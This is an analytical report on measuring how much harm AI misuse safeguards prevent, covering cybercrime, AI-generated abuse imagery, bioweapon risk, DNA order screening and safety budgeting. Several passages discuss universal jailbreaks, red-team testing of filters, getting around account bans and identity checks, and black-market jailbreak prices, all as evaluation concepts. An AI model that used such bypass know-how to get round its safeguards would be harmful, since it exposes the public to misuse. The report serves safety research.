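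With the factors that Anterola and colleagues chose, going from vetted users to filtered public access raises exposure about 120-fold, from $0.32 billion a year to $39.3 billion. This is not an estimate for Fable 5, because their factor for filters assumes that filters remove around 42% of the harm, and Fable 5's may remove far more or somewhat less. The comparison does show how much a developer relies on its filters when it opens a model to everyone. A poor filter matters little when vetting lets few criminals in, but with public access the filters have to provide nearly all the protection.

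The restriction could only delay criminals' access to such a model. About five months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. If withholding a model like Mythos Preview prevents at most $18 billion in harm a year, withholding it for five months would prevent at most about $7 billion. The true figure would be lower, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that April, with safeguards, and it completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts.

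But the delay may have had a more lasting benefit that exposure factors don't capture. Once someone finds and fixes a flaw, criminals can't use it against updated software, even after they get a model as good as Mythos Preview. The benefit depends on how many of the 10,000 flaws were fixed, and how many of the fixed ones criminals would otherwise have found. UK AISI similarly argues that the lag matters because it gives defenders time to prepare.

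Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic had no formal threshold requiring it to restrict Mythos Preview. OpenAI had one for GPT-5.5, and responded with safeguards and a trusted-access programme for some users. Governments can also intervene. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* mentions that US officials allowed a limited return of the Mythos models after earlier restrictions. Nobody could impose similar restrictions on GLM-5.3, because its weights are already public.

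### A harm that AI causes by definition

For cybercrime, both the attributable share and reach are hard to estimate. The attributable share is easier to determine for AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. If the total counts only those images, the share is 100%, because none of them would exist without AI. Coverage then depends on the other factors.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse imagery online and has it taken down, confirmed 245 reports of AI-generated material in 2024, up from 51 in 2023. The 245 reports contained 7,644 images and a few videos. In 2025 the IWF found 3,440 AI-generated videos, up from 13 in 2024. These figures count only what analysts found, so they exclude images that never leave someone's computer. More searching may explain part of the growth, but a rise from 13 to 3,440 videos is too large for that to be the main explanation.

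Coverage here also depends on which total is used. The IWF confirmed 291,273 reports of abuse imagery of all kinds in 2024, and AI-generated material made up less than 0.1% of them. A safeguard that prevented all of that material would have covered 100% of AI-generated imagery but almost none of abuse imagery as a whole. Neither percentage measures harm, because some AI images depict real children, including past victims of abuse, and a single report can contain one image or thousands.

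Much larger numbers come from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation to which technology companies must report such material. Its count of reports related to generative AI rose from 67,000 in 2024 to more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the million came from Amazon, which had found the material while checking data it had collected for training AI models. Amazon was mostly detecting copies of known images already on the internet. Removing them from training data is worthwhile, but a filter that stops a model from generating images would not have prevented any of Amazon's reports. Using the million as the total for AI-generated imagery would therefore badly misstate both the size of the problem and its trend.

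The IWF's 2023 investigation of a dark-web forum found that offenders were using open-weight image models, which run on an ordinary computer without anyone monitoring their use. An image model needs far less hardware than a large language model like GLM-5.2, so cost stops few people from running one. Safeguards on hosted models covered almost none of these offenders' activity.

A later case shows that hosted safeguards still matter. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, xAI's hosted chatbot, had it produce very large numbers of sexualised images of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million such images in eleven days, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, and its definition of a sexualised image is broader than the legal definition of abuse imagery,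 so the 23,000 isn't comparable with the IWF's counts. Still, the case suggests that many people who would never install an image model will misuse a hosted one if its safeguards allow it.

An analyst who measures reach while good safeguards are in place will underestimate it, because offenders whom hosted services turned away appear in the data as users of open-weight models or don't appear at all. The right figure for the coverage chain is the share of harm that would pass through hosted systems if they had no safeguards. That share is hard to observe except when a company's safeguards fail, and a failure at one company may attract people from everywhere else.

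### Where do blocked offenders go?

Criminologists have studied for decades whether preventing crime merely displaces it, as when better locks on one street send burglars to the next. In 1980, West Germany began issuing on-the-spot fines to motorcyclists without helmets. Motorcycle thefts fell from about 153,000 that year to about 54,000 in 1986, apparently because people who stole motorcycles on impulse rarely had a helmet and would soon be stopped. Car thefts rose by only about 6,000, so most of the potential thieves seem to have stolen nothing rather than switched to cars.

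*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crimes harder to commit in a particular situation, such as cameras, lighting and locks. The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved to another place, time, target or method. Guerette and Bowers found this displacement in 26% of the observations. In 27% they found the opposite, called diffusion of benefits, in which crime also fell where nobody had applied the measure. Where they could compare the sizes of the effects, displacement usually cancelled only part of the gain. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) reviewed police operations concentrated in small areas and concluded that nearby areas were, if anything, more likely to benefit than to suffer.

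The 26% is the share of observations in which researchers saw any displacement, not the share of blocked crime that happened anyway, so it can't serve as the displacement factor in the coverage chain. Evaluators also tend to look for displacement close by, so they may miss offenders who went further away or took up a different crime.

The coverage chain counts only a move to an AI system outside the safeguard as displacement. Criminologists would also count a fraudster who stops using chatbots and goes back to writing letters by hand.

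There is good reason to expect people refused by one chatbot to switch to another more often than burglars move to the next street. Burglars prefer areas they know and risk arrest in unfamiliar ones, while opening another chatbot takes a minute and involves little cost or risk. Diffusion of benefits may also be weaker. Criminologists attribute it partly to offenders not knowing where a measure applies, so that a burglar who hears about new cameras also avoids streets that have none. Chatbot users would have less of this uncertainty, because they can ask another chatbot and see whether it helps.

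Some people who misuse AI are like the German motorcycle thieves. Many of Grok's users probably acted on impulse, and a small obstacle may be enough to stop such people for good. A ransomware gang is more like a professional car thief, with a strong reason to look for another way. Displacement is therefore likely to be low where casual users cause most of the attributable harm, and high where professionals do. A novice planning a biological attack is harder to classify. Such a person is determined by definition, but Righetti's comparison with diets and gym memberships suggests that most would give up early, and each obstacle gives them another chance to quit.

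Blocked offenders may also get less help from the model they switch to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a type of attack succeeds 10% of the time without AI, 20% with the best hosted model and 16% with the best open-weight one. An attacker who switches keeps six of the ten percentage points that AI added, or 60%. If 80% of blocked attackers switch and the rest give up, displacement is 80% × 60%, or 48%. Once an open-weight model catches up with the hosted one, attackers who switch lose nothing and displacement rises to 80%, even though the safeguard works as well as before. The open-weight GLM-5.3 nearly caught up with the hosted Mythos Preview in under half a year.

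## How much harm does a working safeguard prevent, and can anyone observe it?

Even if attackers had no other model to switch to, a filter's block rate would not measure the harm it prevents, because people can reword a refused request and try again. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of attempts, each attempt takes a minute, and an attacker needs 50 dangerous answers. If every attempt has the same chance of getting through, each answer takes 100 minutes on average, and all 50 take about 83 hours, or two weeks of full-time work. But the attacker may instead find a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets any request past the safeguards. If finding it also takes 100 minutes, the attacker can have all 50 answers in two and a half hours.

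The filter stops 99% of new tricks whether it delays people by two weeks or by an afternoon, so we can't tell the length of the delay from that figure. A delay prevents harm only if it makes people give up or fail. A ransomware gang might accept the two-week delay and continue, while a novice working alone might quit.

### From delay to harm prevented

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues uses delay to estimate harm. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk is below a certain level. The developer first writes a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. It then pays a "red team" of skilled testers to get answers from the safeguarded chatbot. They may reword requests, take them in any order, and use whatever a novice could find or buy online. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful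 as the chatbot's answer would be without safeguards. Each tester's results form a curve that shows how many requests were answered after a given number of hours.

Account bans need a separate test, because banning the testers would keep interrupting the main one. The developer tells testers when they would have lost their accounts and adds the time they would need to open new ones. Another team estimates that time by trying to get past the identity checks and open new accounts, and experts adjust the result for methods that would be illegal to test. The developer also tries to make the whole estimate cautious. Testers should be more skilled than the average novice, earn more when they get further, and own no shares in the company.

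The calculation then uses one formula for three situations: no chatbot, a chatbot without safeguards, and a chatbot with them.

expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage per success, f(t) describes how long novices persist before they give up, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who persists for time t. The integral is the average chance of success across all novices. Only p(t) differs between the three situations. If a novice needs r answers, makes Q requests per day, and spends E(r) days getting around the safeguards, then

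p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r/Q)

In other words, the novice reaches the same chance of success as before, but later.

Clymer and colleagues leave the parameter values to an interactive website, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose novices make ten attempts a year and each successful attempt causes $1 billion in damage.

| How long the novice persists | Share of novices | Success without a chatbot | Success with an unsafeguarded chatbot | Success with a safeguarded chatbot |
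|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 2 months | 25% | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| 4 months | 15% | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| 8 months | 10% | 4% | 20% | 10% |
| Average | | 0.55% | 5% | 1.85% |
| Expected harm per year | | $55 million | $500 million | $185 million |

The chatbot makes novices four times as fast, so they can do in two months what would take them eight months without it. The safeguards double the time everything takes, which leaves novices only twice as fast as they would be without a chatbot.

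Without safeguards, the chatbot adds $445 million in expected harm a year. With them it adds $130 million, which is the figure the developer compares with its threshold. The safeguards prevent $315 million, or 71% of the harm the chatbot would otherwise add and 63% of the total. In the coverage chain, the attributable share is 89% and efficacy is 71%. The example assumes that everyone uses this chatbot and nobody switches.

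The safeguards in this example prevent harm even though testers eventually get an answer to every request, because most novices run out of patience before the chatbot has helped them much. A developer who counted only the requests that testers never got answered would conclude that the safeguards were useless. If the safeguards made everything take four times as long, the chatbot would add no harm. If someone published a universal jailbreak that worked immediately, expected harm would go back up to $500 million.

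The least certain input is how long attackers persist, which nobody has measured. It affects the amount of harm prevented much more than the share prevented. If every novice persisted for eight months, the safeguards would prevent 63% of the added harm instead of 71%, but the amount prevented would rise from $315 million to $1 billion a year.

An estimate that holds the number of attempts fixed also leaves out people who never try because they have heard that chatbots refuse, and people who try only because a chatbot exists.

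The method suits biology better than most cybercrime. Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests, and a fraudster may need only one good email. The developer also needs time to react. In one of their simulations, safeguards suddenly fail completely, and the risk takes three months to pass the threshold because novices still have a lot of work left. Fixing the problem within a month is fast enough in that case, but would be far too slow for an attack that takes days.

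### What experts expect safeguards to achieve

Clymer and colleagues estimate the effect of safeguards from its components, while Williams and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to estimate it directly. They surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert forecast was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted three measures: closed weights for the leading models, protection against jailbreaks, and a law in major economies requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

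AI therefore adds 0.95 percentage points of risk, and the package removes 0.85 of them, which is about 89% of the added risk and 68% of the total.

These percentages come from differences between medians, so they may not match what any expert believes. Suppose three experts put the risk with AI at 0.5%, 1.25% and 5%, and the risk with the package at 0.4%, 1.2% and 0.1%, respectively. The medians are 1.25% and 0.4%, as in the survey. But the experts expect the package to cut the total risk by 20%, 4% and 98%, so their median reduction is 20%, compared with the 68% calculated from the medians. The real answers were probably less erratic, because people who give a high number for one question tend to give high numbers for similar ones.

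The 89% is also too high as an estimate of what safeguards on AI could do. Screening DNA orders would stop some attackers who never used AI, so it should lower the 0.3% baseline too. If it lowered the baseline to 0.2%, AI would still add 0.2 percentage points with the package in place, so the package would have removed 79% of the risk AI adds.

The study's published summary gives figures only for the whole package, and many combinations of separate effects would fit them. If the AI measures and DNA screening each removed two thirds of the added risk and worked independently, a third of a third would remain, so together they would remove 89%. They would also remove 89% if one removed 80% and the other 45%. A company that quoted the 89% as the effect of its own filters would also be counting the effects of closed weights and DNA screening.

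Part of the package may no longer be available. TIME reported that the experts answered between December 2024 and February 2025, and Chinese developers have since published capable open-weight models. A law could still keep future models closed, but it couldn't recall these.

Another reason for caution is that people are not very good at predicting how they would react to events that haven't happened. The same experts said the annual risk would be 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most of them didn't expect this until after 2030, but Williams and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do it in April 2025. If the experts had predicted their own reaction correctly, the median forecast should then have risen to 1.5%. When Parry and colleagues later asked a new set of forecasters about a similar event in 2028, their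 median forecast was still 0.3%.

This is an imperfect test because the second survey had different participants and also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. Some participants may also have assumed that safeguards would work. According to TIME, the institute plans to ask the original experts again, which would be a fairer check. For now, the 0.4% figure is best treated as evidence that experts think safeguards would help a lot, not as a measurement of how much they would help.

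### Screening DNA orders

DNA screening acts on a later step than a chatbot filter. Companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check that suspicious customers have a legitimate purpose. This works the same whether the buyer got help from a filtered chatbot, an open-weight model or a textbook, so the share of harm attributable to AI doesn't limit how much harm screening can prevent. Screening doesn't stop attackers who get a pathogen by other means, such as theft.

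Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have agreed to screen the orders they receive. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, estimates that members hold 80% of the world market and that about one order in five goes unscreened.

If 80% of the market screens, someone who picks a supplier at random will encounter screening four times out of five, but someone who looks for a supplier that doesn't screen might never encounter it. Screening therefore wouldn't necessarily stop 80% of attackers. For determined attackers, getting the last fifth of the market to screen could matter more than the four fifths that already do. Impatient attackers may be put off by the delay of searching for a supplier, so partial screening may already stop quite a few of them.

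Screening also misses some dangerous orders. Stewart writes in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* that many systems look for similarity to known pathogens, false alarms need expensive human review, and some laboratories can now print DNA on their own machines. He also cites a recent test suggesting that software updates could catch most sequences disguised with current AI tools.

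Legal requirements for nucleic acid synthesis screening are patchy. According to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, more than 50 countries have export controls that make screening necessary, but these generally punish a company only for sending dangerous material abroad without a licence. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that British guidance is voluntary and that a proposed EU law would fine companies up to 5% of annual revenue.

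In the United States, a 2024 framework required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from companies that screen orders. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a revised or new framework intended to cover private buyers too. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a government web page, lists the new version as forthcoming, while NTI's *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks* mentions a new policy that covers federal grantees but no one else. Either way, private buyers can still use a company that doesn't screen.

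A funding rule can still affect people without funding, because a DNA company that wants university customers has to adopt screening. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that Americans buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. They also estimate that American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, since foreign companies would have to comply to sell in the United States.

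*Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites a British analysis which found that screening provides about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Nobody has observed those benefits, so the ratio depends on an assumed chance of attack. The benefit per £1 would be 35p if the true chance were ten times lower than assumed, and £35 if it were ten times higher.

### Would a change in cybercrime show up?

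Forecasts and risk models would matter less if people could introduce a safeguard and watch what happened. This should be easier with cybercrime, because it happens every day. Anterola and colleagues argue that cyber risk estimates are based on counts of things such as breach reports, so data can correct a wrong estimate.

Very large forecasting errors would be easy to detect. If a forecaster predicted that AI would multiply losses by ten within a year, it would soon be clear whether that had happened. But Lukosiute and colleagues concluded that the data are too poor to show an AI-driven rise directly. A 20% rise in their $500 billion baseline would add $100 billion, only a ninth of the width of the baseline's confidence interval.

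This comparison is somewhat too pessimistic because many errors stay the same from year to year. A survey that always misses half of all losses may still show the right trend. Even so, a trend of this size is hard to detect. In the British survey of 2,180 businesses that the baseline draws on, about 150 (6.9%) had suffered a bad outcome such as stolen money. A 20% rise would bring that share to 8.3%. If we treat the surveys as simple random samples, two surveys of this size would have only about a 40% chance of showing a statistically significant difference.

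A safeguard's effect is likely to be much smaller than 20%. Each survey would need about half a million businesses, more than a third of British businesses with employees, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2% fall in the number of victims. A 2% fall in losses would be even harder to detect, because a few large incidents account for so much of the money.

Detecting a change would still leave its cause unclear. Losses that Americans reported to the FBI rose 26% between 2024 and 2025. Criminals' use of AI may explain part of the rise, but so may better reporting or a boom in fake investments. If a new safeguard had prevented 2% of 2025 losses, the total would have risen about 23% instead, and no one could have told from the figures that the safeguard was working.

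### Two thousand quiet years

For epidemics, there are almost no events to count. Righetti estimates that without AI, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker is 0.15%. Confirming from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the risk is no higher than this would take about 2,000 years without such an epidemic. If the annual risk is r, the chance of n years in a row without an event is (1 − r)^n, which at r = 0.15% first falls below 5% at 1,996 years. The risk would also have to stay constant throughout, while AI models change every few months.

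Telling Righetti's two scenarios apart would take less time, but still far too long. The chance of ten years without an event is 98.5% if the annual risk is 0.15%, and 90% if it is 1.05%, his estimate with AI. Someone who first thought the two risks equally likely would still give the higher one a 48% chance after ten such years.

A single epidemic would be much more informative. It is seven times as likely in any year at the higher risk, so seeing one would raise the same person's confidence that the risk is the higher one from 50% to about 88%. This asymmetry makes a safeguard hard to defend. Decades without an epidemic would look almost the same whether the safeguard had worked or people had just been lucky, but a single epidemic would look like proof that the safeguard was inadequate, even though a very good one would still let some attacks through. Investigators might also never learn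 whether AI had played any part unless they recovered the attacker's chat records.

Smaller attacks are more common, so researchers could count those instead. Tin and colleagues' database has about four biological events a year. If AI doubled that number, researchers could probably detect the change by comparing the five years before it (about 20 events) with the five years after (about 40). Detecting a 20% rise would take about a century of data on each side. Also, a rise in the likelihood of small, mostly non-contagious attacks might not make epidemics more likely.

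### Evidence that could arrive sooner

Leading indicators are measurements that should change before the amount of harm does. The obvious one for safeguards is how long skilled testers need to get past them. Clymer and colleagues want developers to keep measuring this after release, partly by offering public rewards for reporting jailbreaks. They also suggest that a developer buy jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls to what a novice could afford. These prices would be useful to track because buyers and sellers have money at stake and no reason to make the safeguard look better than it is. A fall from $20,000 to $200 would be a clear warning, although it wouldn't show how many buyers meant to do harm.

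The success of novices in laboratory trials is another leading indicator. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues raised their estimates of the risk when they imagined a trial with a large effect. They also agreed more after seeing the results of the real trial, but they had seen each other's forecasts too, so some of the agreement may be imitation. Of the 15 who had predicted the trial most accurately, six lowered their forecast of an outbreak, eight left it unchanged and one raised it. The group's median forecast fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

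The weakness of every leading indicator is its link to the harm. If forecasters are wrong about how much novices' skill matters, measuring that skill more precisely won't help.

A staged release could test some of these links. Suppose a developer applies a stricter filter to a random half of its accounts a few months before the rest. The two groups will be alike except for the filter, so the developer can compare how many people in each keep making harmful requests and for how long. This would provide some evidence about f(t), the input to the safety case that nobody has measured. It wouldn't show whether the people who stopped had given up or moved to another model. The design is also acceptable only if the existing filter is good enough, because a developer shouldn't leave half its accounts under a weak bioweapons filter for the sake of an experiment.

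A developer could also introduce a safeguard in some countries earlier than in others and compare crime rates. This method would often fail for fraud, because many fraudsters target victims abroad and can hide their own location. It is more promising for harms in which the offender and the victim usually live near each other, such as fake sexual images of classmates.

Before-and-after comparisons work best when the effect is large, sudden and specific. Motorcycle thefts in Germany dropped visibly after police began fining riders without helmets, and researchers could use car thefts to estimate how many thieves had switched. Similarly, when a company tightens its AI image filter, researchers can count new images on the sites where its users post them, and count images made with other tools to see whether users switched. But companies tend to tighten filters just after a scandal, when misuse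 is at its peak and might have fallen anyway. Researchers would need several months of earlier data to separate the filter's effect from that decline.

When a developer publishes a powerful model's weights, people gain access to it without the developer's filters on a known date, which allows the same comparison in reverse. If the filters on hosted models had been preventing a lot of crime, the kinds of crime the new model helps with should rise in the following months compared with kinds it doesn't help with. The absence of a publicly attributed attack in the first weeks after Z.ai released GLM-5.3 is a very weak version of this test. A better test would choose the types of crime in advance and track them for a year or more, though other models released during that time would make the result harder to interpret.

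Incident reports can't show how much harm a safeguard prevented, but like police records of seized computers, they can help estimate reach. If 30 of 300 randomly chosen cases involved a particular company's models, the true share would probably be between about 7% and 13%, which is far more precise than most estimates in this field. Incident reports could also help with displacement if investigators always recorded which model the attacker used, for which step, whether the model refused, and what the attacker did next.

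The safeguard worked on people who gave up after a refusal, but they won't appear in those reports. The developer may be the only one with a record of them. In the safety case, a developer bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests and reports the worst to the police. If the police later followed up on, say, 200 of the people reported, they could estimate how many had stopped, how many had found another model, and how many had never been dangerous.

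## Does safety spending follow the share of harm, and should it?

Figures on AI safety spending tend to be totals for an organisation or an industry, so they don't show how much goes toward each harm. One figure for a single harm comes from *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The essay puts the cost of Anthropic's bioweapons filters at close to 5% of the total cost of running some of its models.

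### What the money figures show

A rough ceiling on that cost is $780 million a year. *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese news article about Anthropic's stock-market filing, reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, with computing and infrastructure costs equal to 48% of that, or about $7.8 billion. Five percent of $7.8 billion is $390 million, which doubles over a full year at the same rate. The biological filters probably cost much less, because the 5% applies only to some models and only to the cost of running them. Filters for other harms would add to the total.

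Governments and charities mostly pay for research and testing. In 2023 the British government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, and in 2024 the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute that became CAISI. Both bodies test models for cyber and biological risks, but these totals aren't broken down by risk. Early in 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research. It sorted the work into 21 research areas, such as jailbreaks, rather than by harms such as fraud or epidemics. It funds biosecurity through a separate programme, so a grant for better masks counts as biosecurity even though masks would also protect people from an AI-assisted attack.

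Defences outside the model cost far more, at least in cybersecurity. The world spends about $200 billion a year on cybersecurity, roughly 250 times the upper bound on the cost of Anthropic's biological filters. Most of that money would be spent even without AI, and nobody can say how much of it is due to AI-assisted attackers. For DNA screening, the British estimate of £3.50 in benefits per £1 spent doesn't show how much anyone spends.

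These figures can't show whether spending follows harm. Better bookkeeping would help only up to a point, because much of the spending protects against several harms at once. Research that makes jailbreaks harder could reduce fraud, hacking and biological attacks, and any split of its cost among the three would be arbitrary.

Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* argues more broadly that spending on the institutions that have to absorb AI is a tiny fraction of spending on making it more capable. That may justify a larger safety budget, but it doesn't show how to divide the budget among harms.

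### Counting papers and incidents

Research papers are easier to count than safety spending. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found that 1,178 of 9,439 generative AI papers from leading companies and universities, or about 12%, were on safety and reliability. The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on aligning models and testing them before release, while attention to problems that appear once people use a model, such as bias, declined.

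For the harm side of the comparison, researchers often use the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of events in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, reports that by October 2025 it had indexed more than 1,200 incidents since November 2020, including 279 added in 2025. She identifies six ways the harm came about. The three intentional ones are systems built to do harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on AI systems. The three unintentional ones are errors by the AI, failures of the people supervising it, and what she calls integration harm, in which a system does damage because of where someone deployed it. The filters and refusals discussed so far act mainly on misuse.

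Hoffmann also finds that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capability, since many incidents involve simple, single-purpose systems. Compared with the paper counts, this looks like a mismatch, because companies study how powerful general models behave before release, while many recorded harms come from less powerful systems already in use.

But the database is a poor measure of how common each harm is. It depends on journalists, so it overrepresents incidents that make good stories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI helps commit 10,000 small frauds and make 20 fake videos of celebrities. If newspapers report one fraud in a thousand and half of the videos, the database will contain ten of each. An analyst who divided the research budget in proportion to incident counts would then give the two problems equal shares.

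The gap between recorded and actual cases is large. The FBI received 22,364 complaints involving AI in 2025, about 80 times as many as the 279 incidents added to the database by October. Some of the difference arises because a single database entry can stand for many related cases. The database also doesn't weight entries by severity, so a $6 billion theft and an offensive chatbot reply can each count as one incident. Hoffmann notes that some harms, such as students learning less because they rely on AI, never appear as separate events.

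Counts of papers have similar problems. The $1.9 million Active Site trial produced one main paper, while a researcher with a laptop can test jailbreaks in a few weeks. Research topics also don't match types of incidents. A paper on interpreting a model's internal workings might eventually reduce fraud, or every harm a little, or none. If a topic's share of papers differs from its share of incidents, that is a reason to look at the topic more closely, but it isn't evidence that the topic gets too much or too little money.

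### Where the next dollar should go

Even with perfect data, spending in proportion to harm would usually be a mistake, because a problem's share of harm doesn't show how much harm more spending would prevent. The usual rule in economics is that the next dollar should go wherever it prevents the most expected harm.

Suppose one pathway causes 90% of a harm and a second causes 10%. Another dollar would prevent $2 of harm if spent on the first pathway, perhaps because the cheap measures there are already in place, and $5 if spent on the second. The next dollar should go to the second pathway, even though it causes only a tenth of the harm.

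The small pathway shouldn't necessarily get all the money, because returns usually fall as spending grows. People tend to adopt the best measures first. Suppose someone has $10 million to spend, and after the first $4 million, each extra dollar on the small pathway prevents only $1 of harm.

| Large pathway | Small pathway | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Nothing | $20 million |
| $9 million | $1 million | $23 million |
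| Nothing | $10 million | $26 million |
| $6 million | $4 million | $32 million |

The second row divides the money in proportion to the shares of harm. The last row shows the best possible split, which prevents 39% more harm than the second row with the same money.

Let Hᵢ(xᵢ) be the expected harm that remains in pathway i after someone spends xᵢ on it. If returns fall smoothly, the best split makes −Hᵢ′(xᵢ), the harm prevented by the last dollar, equal across all the pathways that get money. If the last dollar prevented more harm in one of these pathways than in another, moving a dollar to the first from the second would prevent more harm in total.

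Spending in proportion to harm satisfies this rule in one special case, where each doubling of spending on any pathway prevents the same percentage of that pathway's original harm. The harm prevented is then k × hᵢ × ln(xᵢ) plus a constant, where hᵢ is the pathway's original harm, xᵢ is the spending on it, and k is the same for every pathway. The last dollar prevents k × hᵢ/xᵢ, which is equal across pathways only when spending is proportional to harm. Matching spending to the shares of harm is therefore a defensible starting point for someone who knows the shares but nothing about what any safeguard costs or achieves. It is no longer defensible once there is evidence that some measures work better than others.

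The coverage chain can supply part of that evidence. In the cybercrime example at the start of this report, total losses were $100 million, the attributable share was 13%, reach was 60% and displacement was 50%. Suppose $100,000 would raise the filter's efficacy from 50% to 60%. Coverage would rise by 13% × 60% × 10% × 50%, or 0.39 percentage points, which would prevent $390,000 of losses a year. Each dollar would prevent $3.90 of harm, which is a good return even though the filter covers only about 2% of the total.

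A high return on past spending doesn't guarantee a high return on the next dollar. In the invented safety case for a chatbot, the safeguards prevented $315 million in expected harm a year, which could justify a large existing budget. But only $130 million of the harm added by the chatbot remained, so further improvements could prevent at most that much.

### Reasons to ignore the record

Past harm is an especially bad guide to rare catastrophes. No terrorist has caused an epidemic, so a budget based on recorded deaths would include almost nothing for preventing one. Amodei acknowledges that AI-led cyberattacks have already happened, but he worries most about biological attacks, because they could kill millions and would be hard to defend against.

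Amodei also argues that the record of past attacks might be misleading. People able to make a dangerous virus have usually spent years in training and have careers to lose, so they rarely want to kill at random. People who do want to kill at random usually lack the skill and discipline to make one. If AI gives the second group the skills of the first, the low number of past attacks is a poor guide to the future. Amodei thinks the best objection is that such people may still lack the patience or the desire to try. He considers this "very flimsy protection to rely on", since it has to fail only once.

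Whether spending to prevent a disaster is justified depends on the disaster's probability as well as its size. In the earlier invented example, a 1% annual chance of a $1 trillion epidemic gives an expected harm of $10 billion a year. Filters that cost $780 million would pay for themselves if they covered about 8% of that harm. If the chance were 0.01%, the expected harm would be $100 million a year, and even filters that covered all of it would cost more than they saved. Amodei's argument therefore depends on an estimate like Righetti's, however uncertain it is.

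Cost is another reason not to allocate safety spending strictly by share of harm. A cheap filter can be worth running even on a pathway with little expected harm, and DNA screening may be similarly good value. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers filled an order that contained the sequence of the 1918 flu virus. Such a high failure rate suggests fairly simple improvements are still available, though they would do less against attackers who try several suppliers.

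The record of harm also lags behind AI capabilities, so defences funded only after losses appear will probably come too late. Money spent this year on training staff, setting up trials or replacing old software may take a year or more to have any effect, so it should go where the harm will be by then. Even experts' forecasts of when AI could enable destructive computer worms already seem to have put it too far in the future.

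The best use of a dollar depends on who is spending it. Only Anthropic can put a filter on its hosted models, while police forces, hospitals and DNA companies can do things that Anthropic can't. A developer may therefore be right to spend most of its safety money on its own models, even if they account for a small part of the total harm.

Developers also have a reason to spend too little. The filters reduce a company's profits, but most of the people they protect aren't its customers. Amodei fears a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company saves money by removing its filters and everyone ends up less safe. He hopes voluntary standards and outside testing will help but thinks laws may be necessary. A law would also prevent more harm per dollar than one company's filter does, since it would leave blocked users with fewer unfiltered models to switch to.

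### The case for resilience

All of this assumes that safeguards on AI models deserve a large part of the money. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) want to put resilience at the centre instead. They call resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, "the most neglected component today". They regard the alignment of AI models as one defence among many, and they expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever any one developer does.

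The idea has been around for some time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argued that limiting what models can do should not be society's only response to AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) made resilience its main approach to catastrophic risk, and Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) calls for making it a core part of national AI strategy.

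Kapoor and Narayanan give the fullest version of this argument in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that keeping dangerous models out of people's hands is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is very hard to make or get. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and they estimate that the models anyone can use are at most a few months behind the best ones. A government determined to stop the spread would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to hosted ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers, and most of the burden would fall on people who had done nothing wrong.

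Kapoor and Narayanan's main historical example is the internet. When worms began to spread through networks, software companies built safer browsers and operating systems, released fixes faster, and paid people who reported flaws. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Automated programs have long been better at finding flaws than unaided people, and anyone can download them, yet they came to be used mainly for defence. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the change was painful, and that for a while teenagers could take major websites offline.

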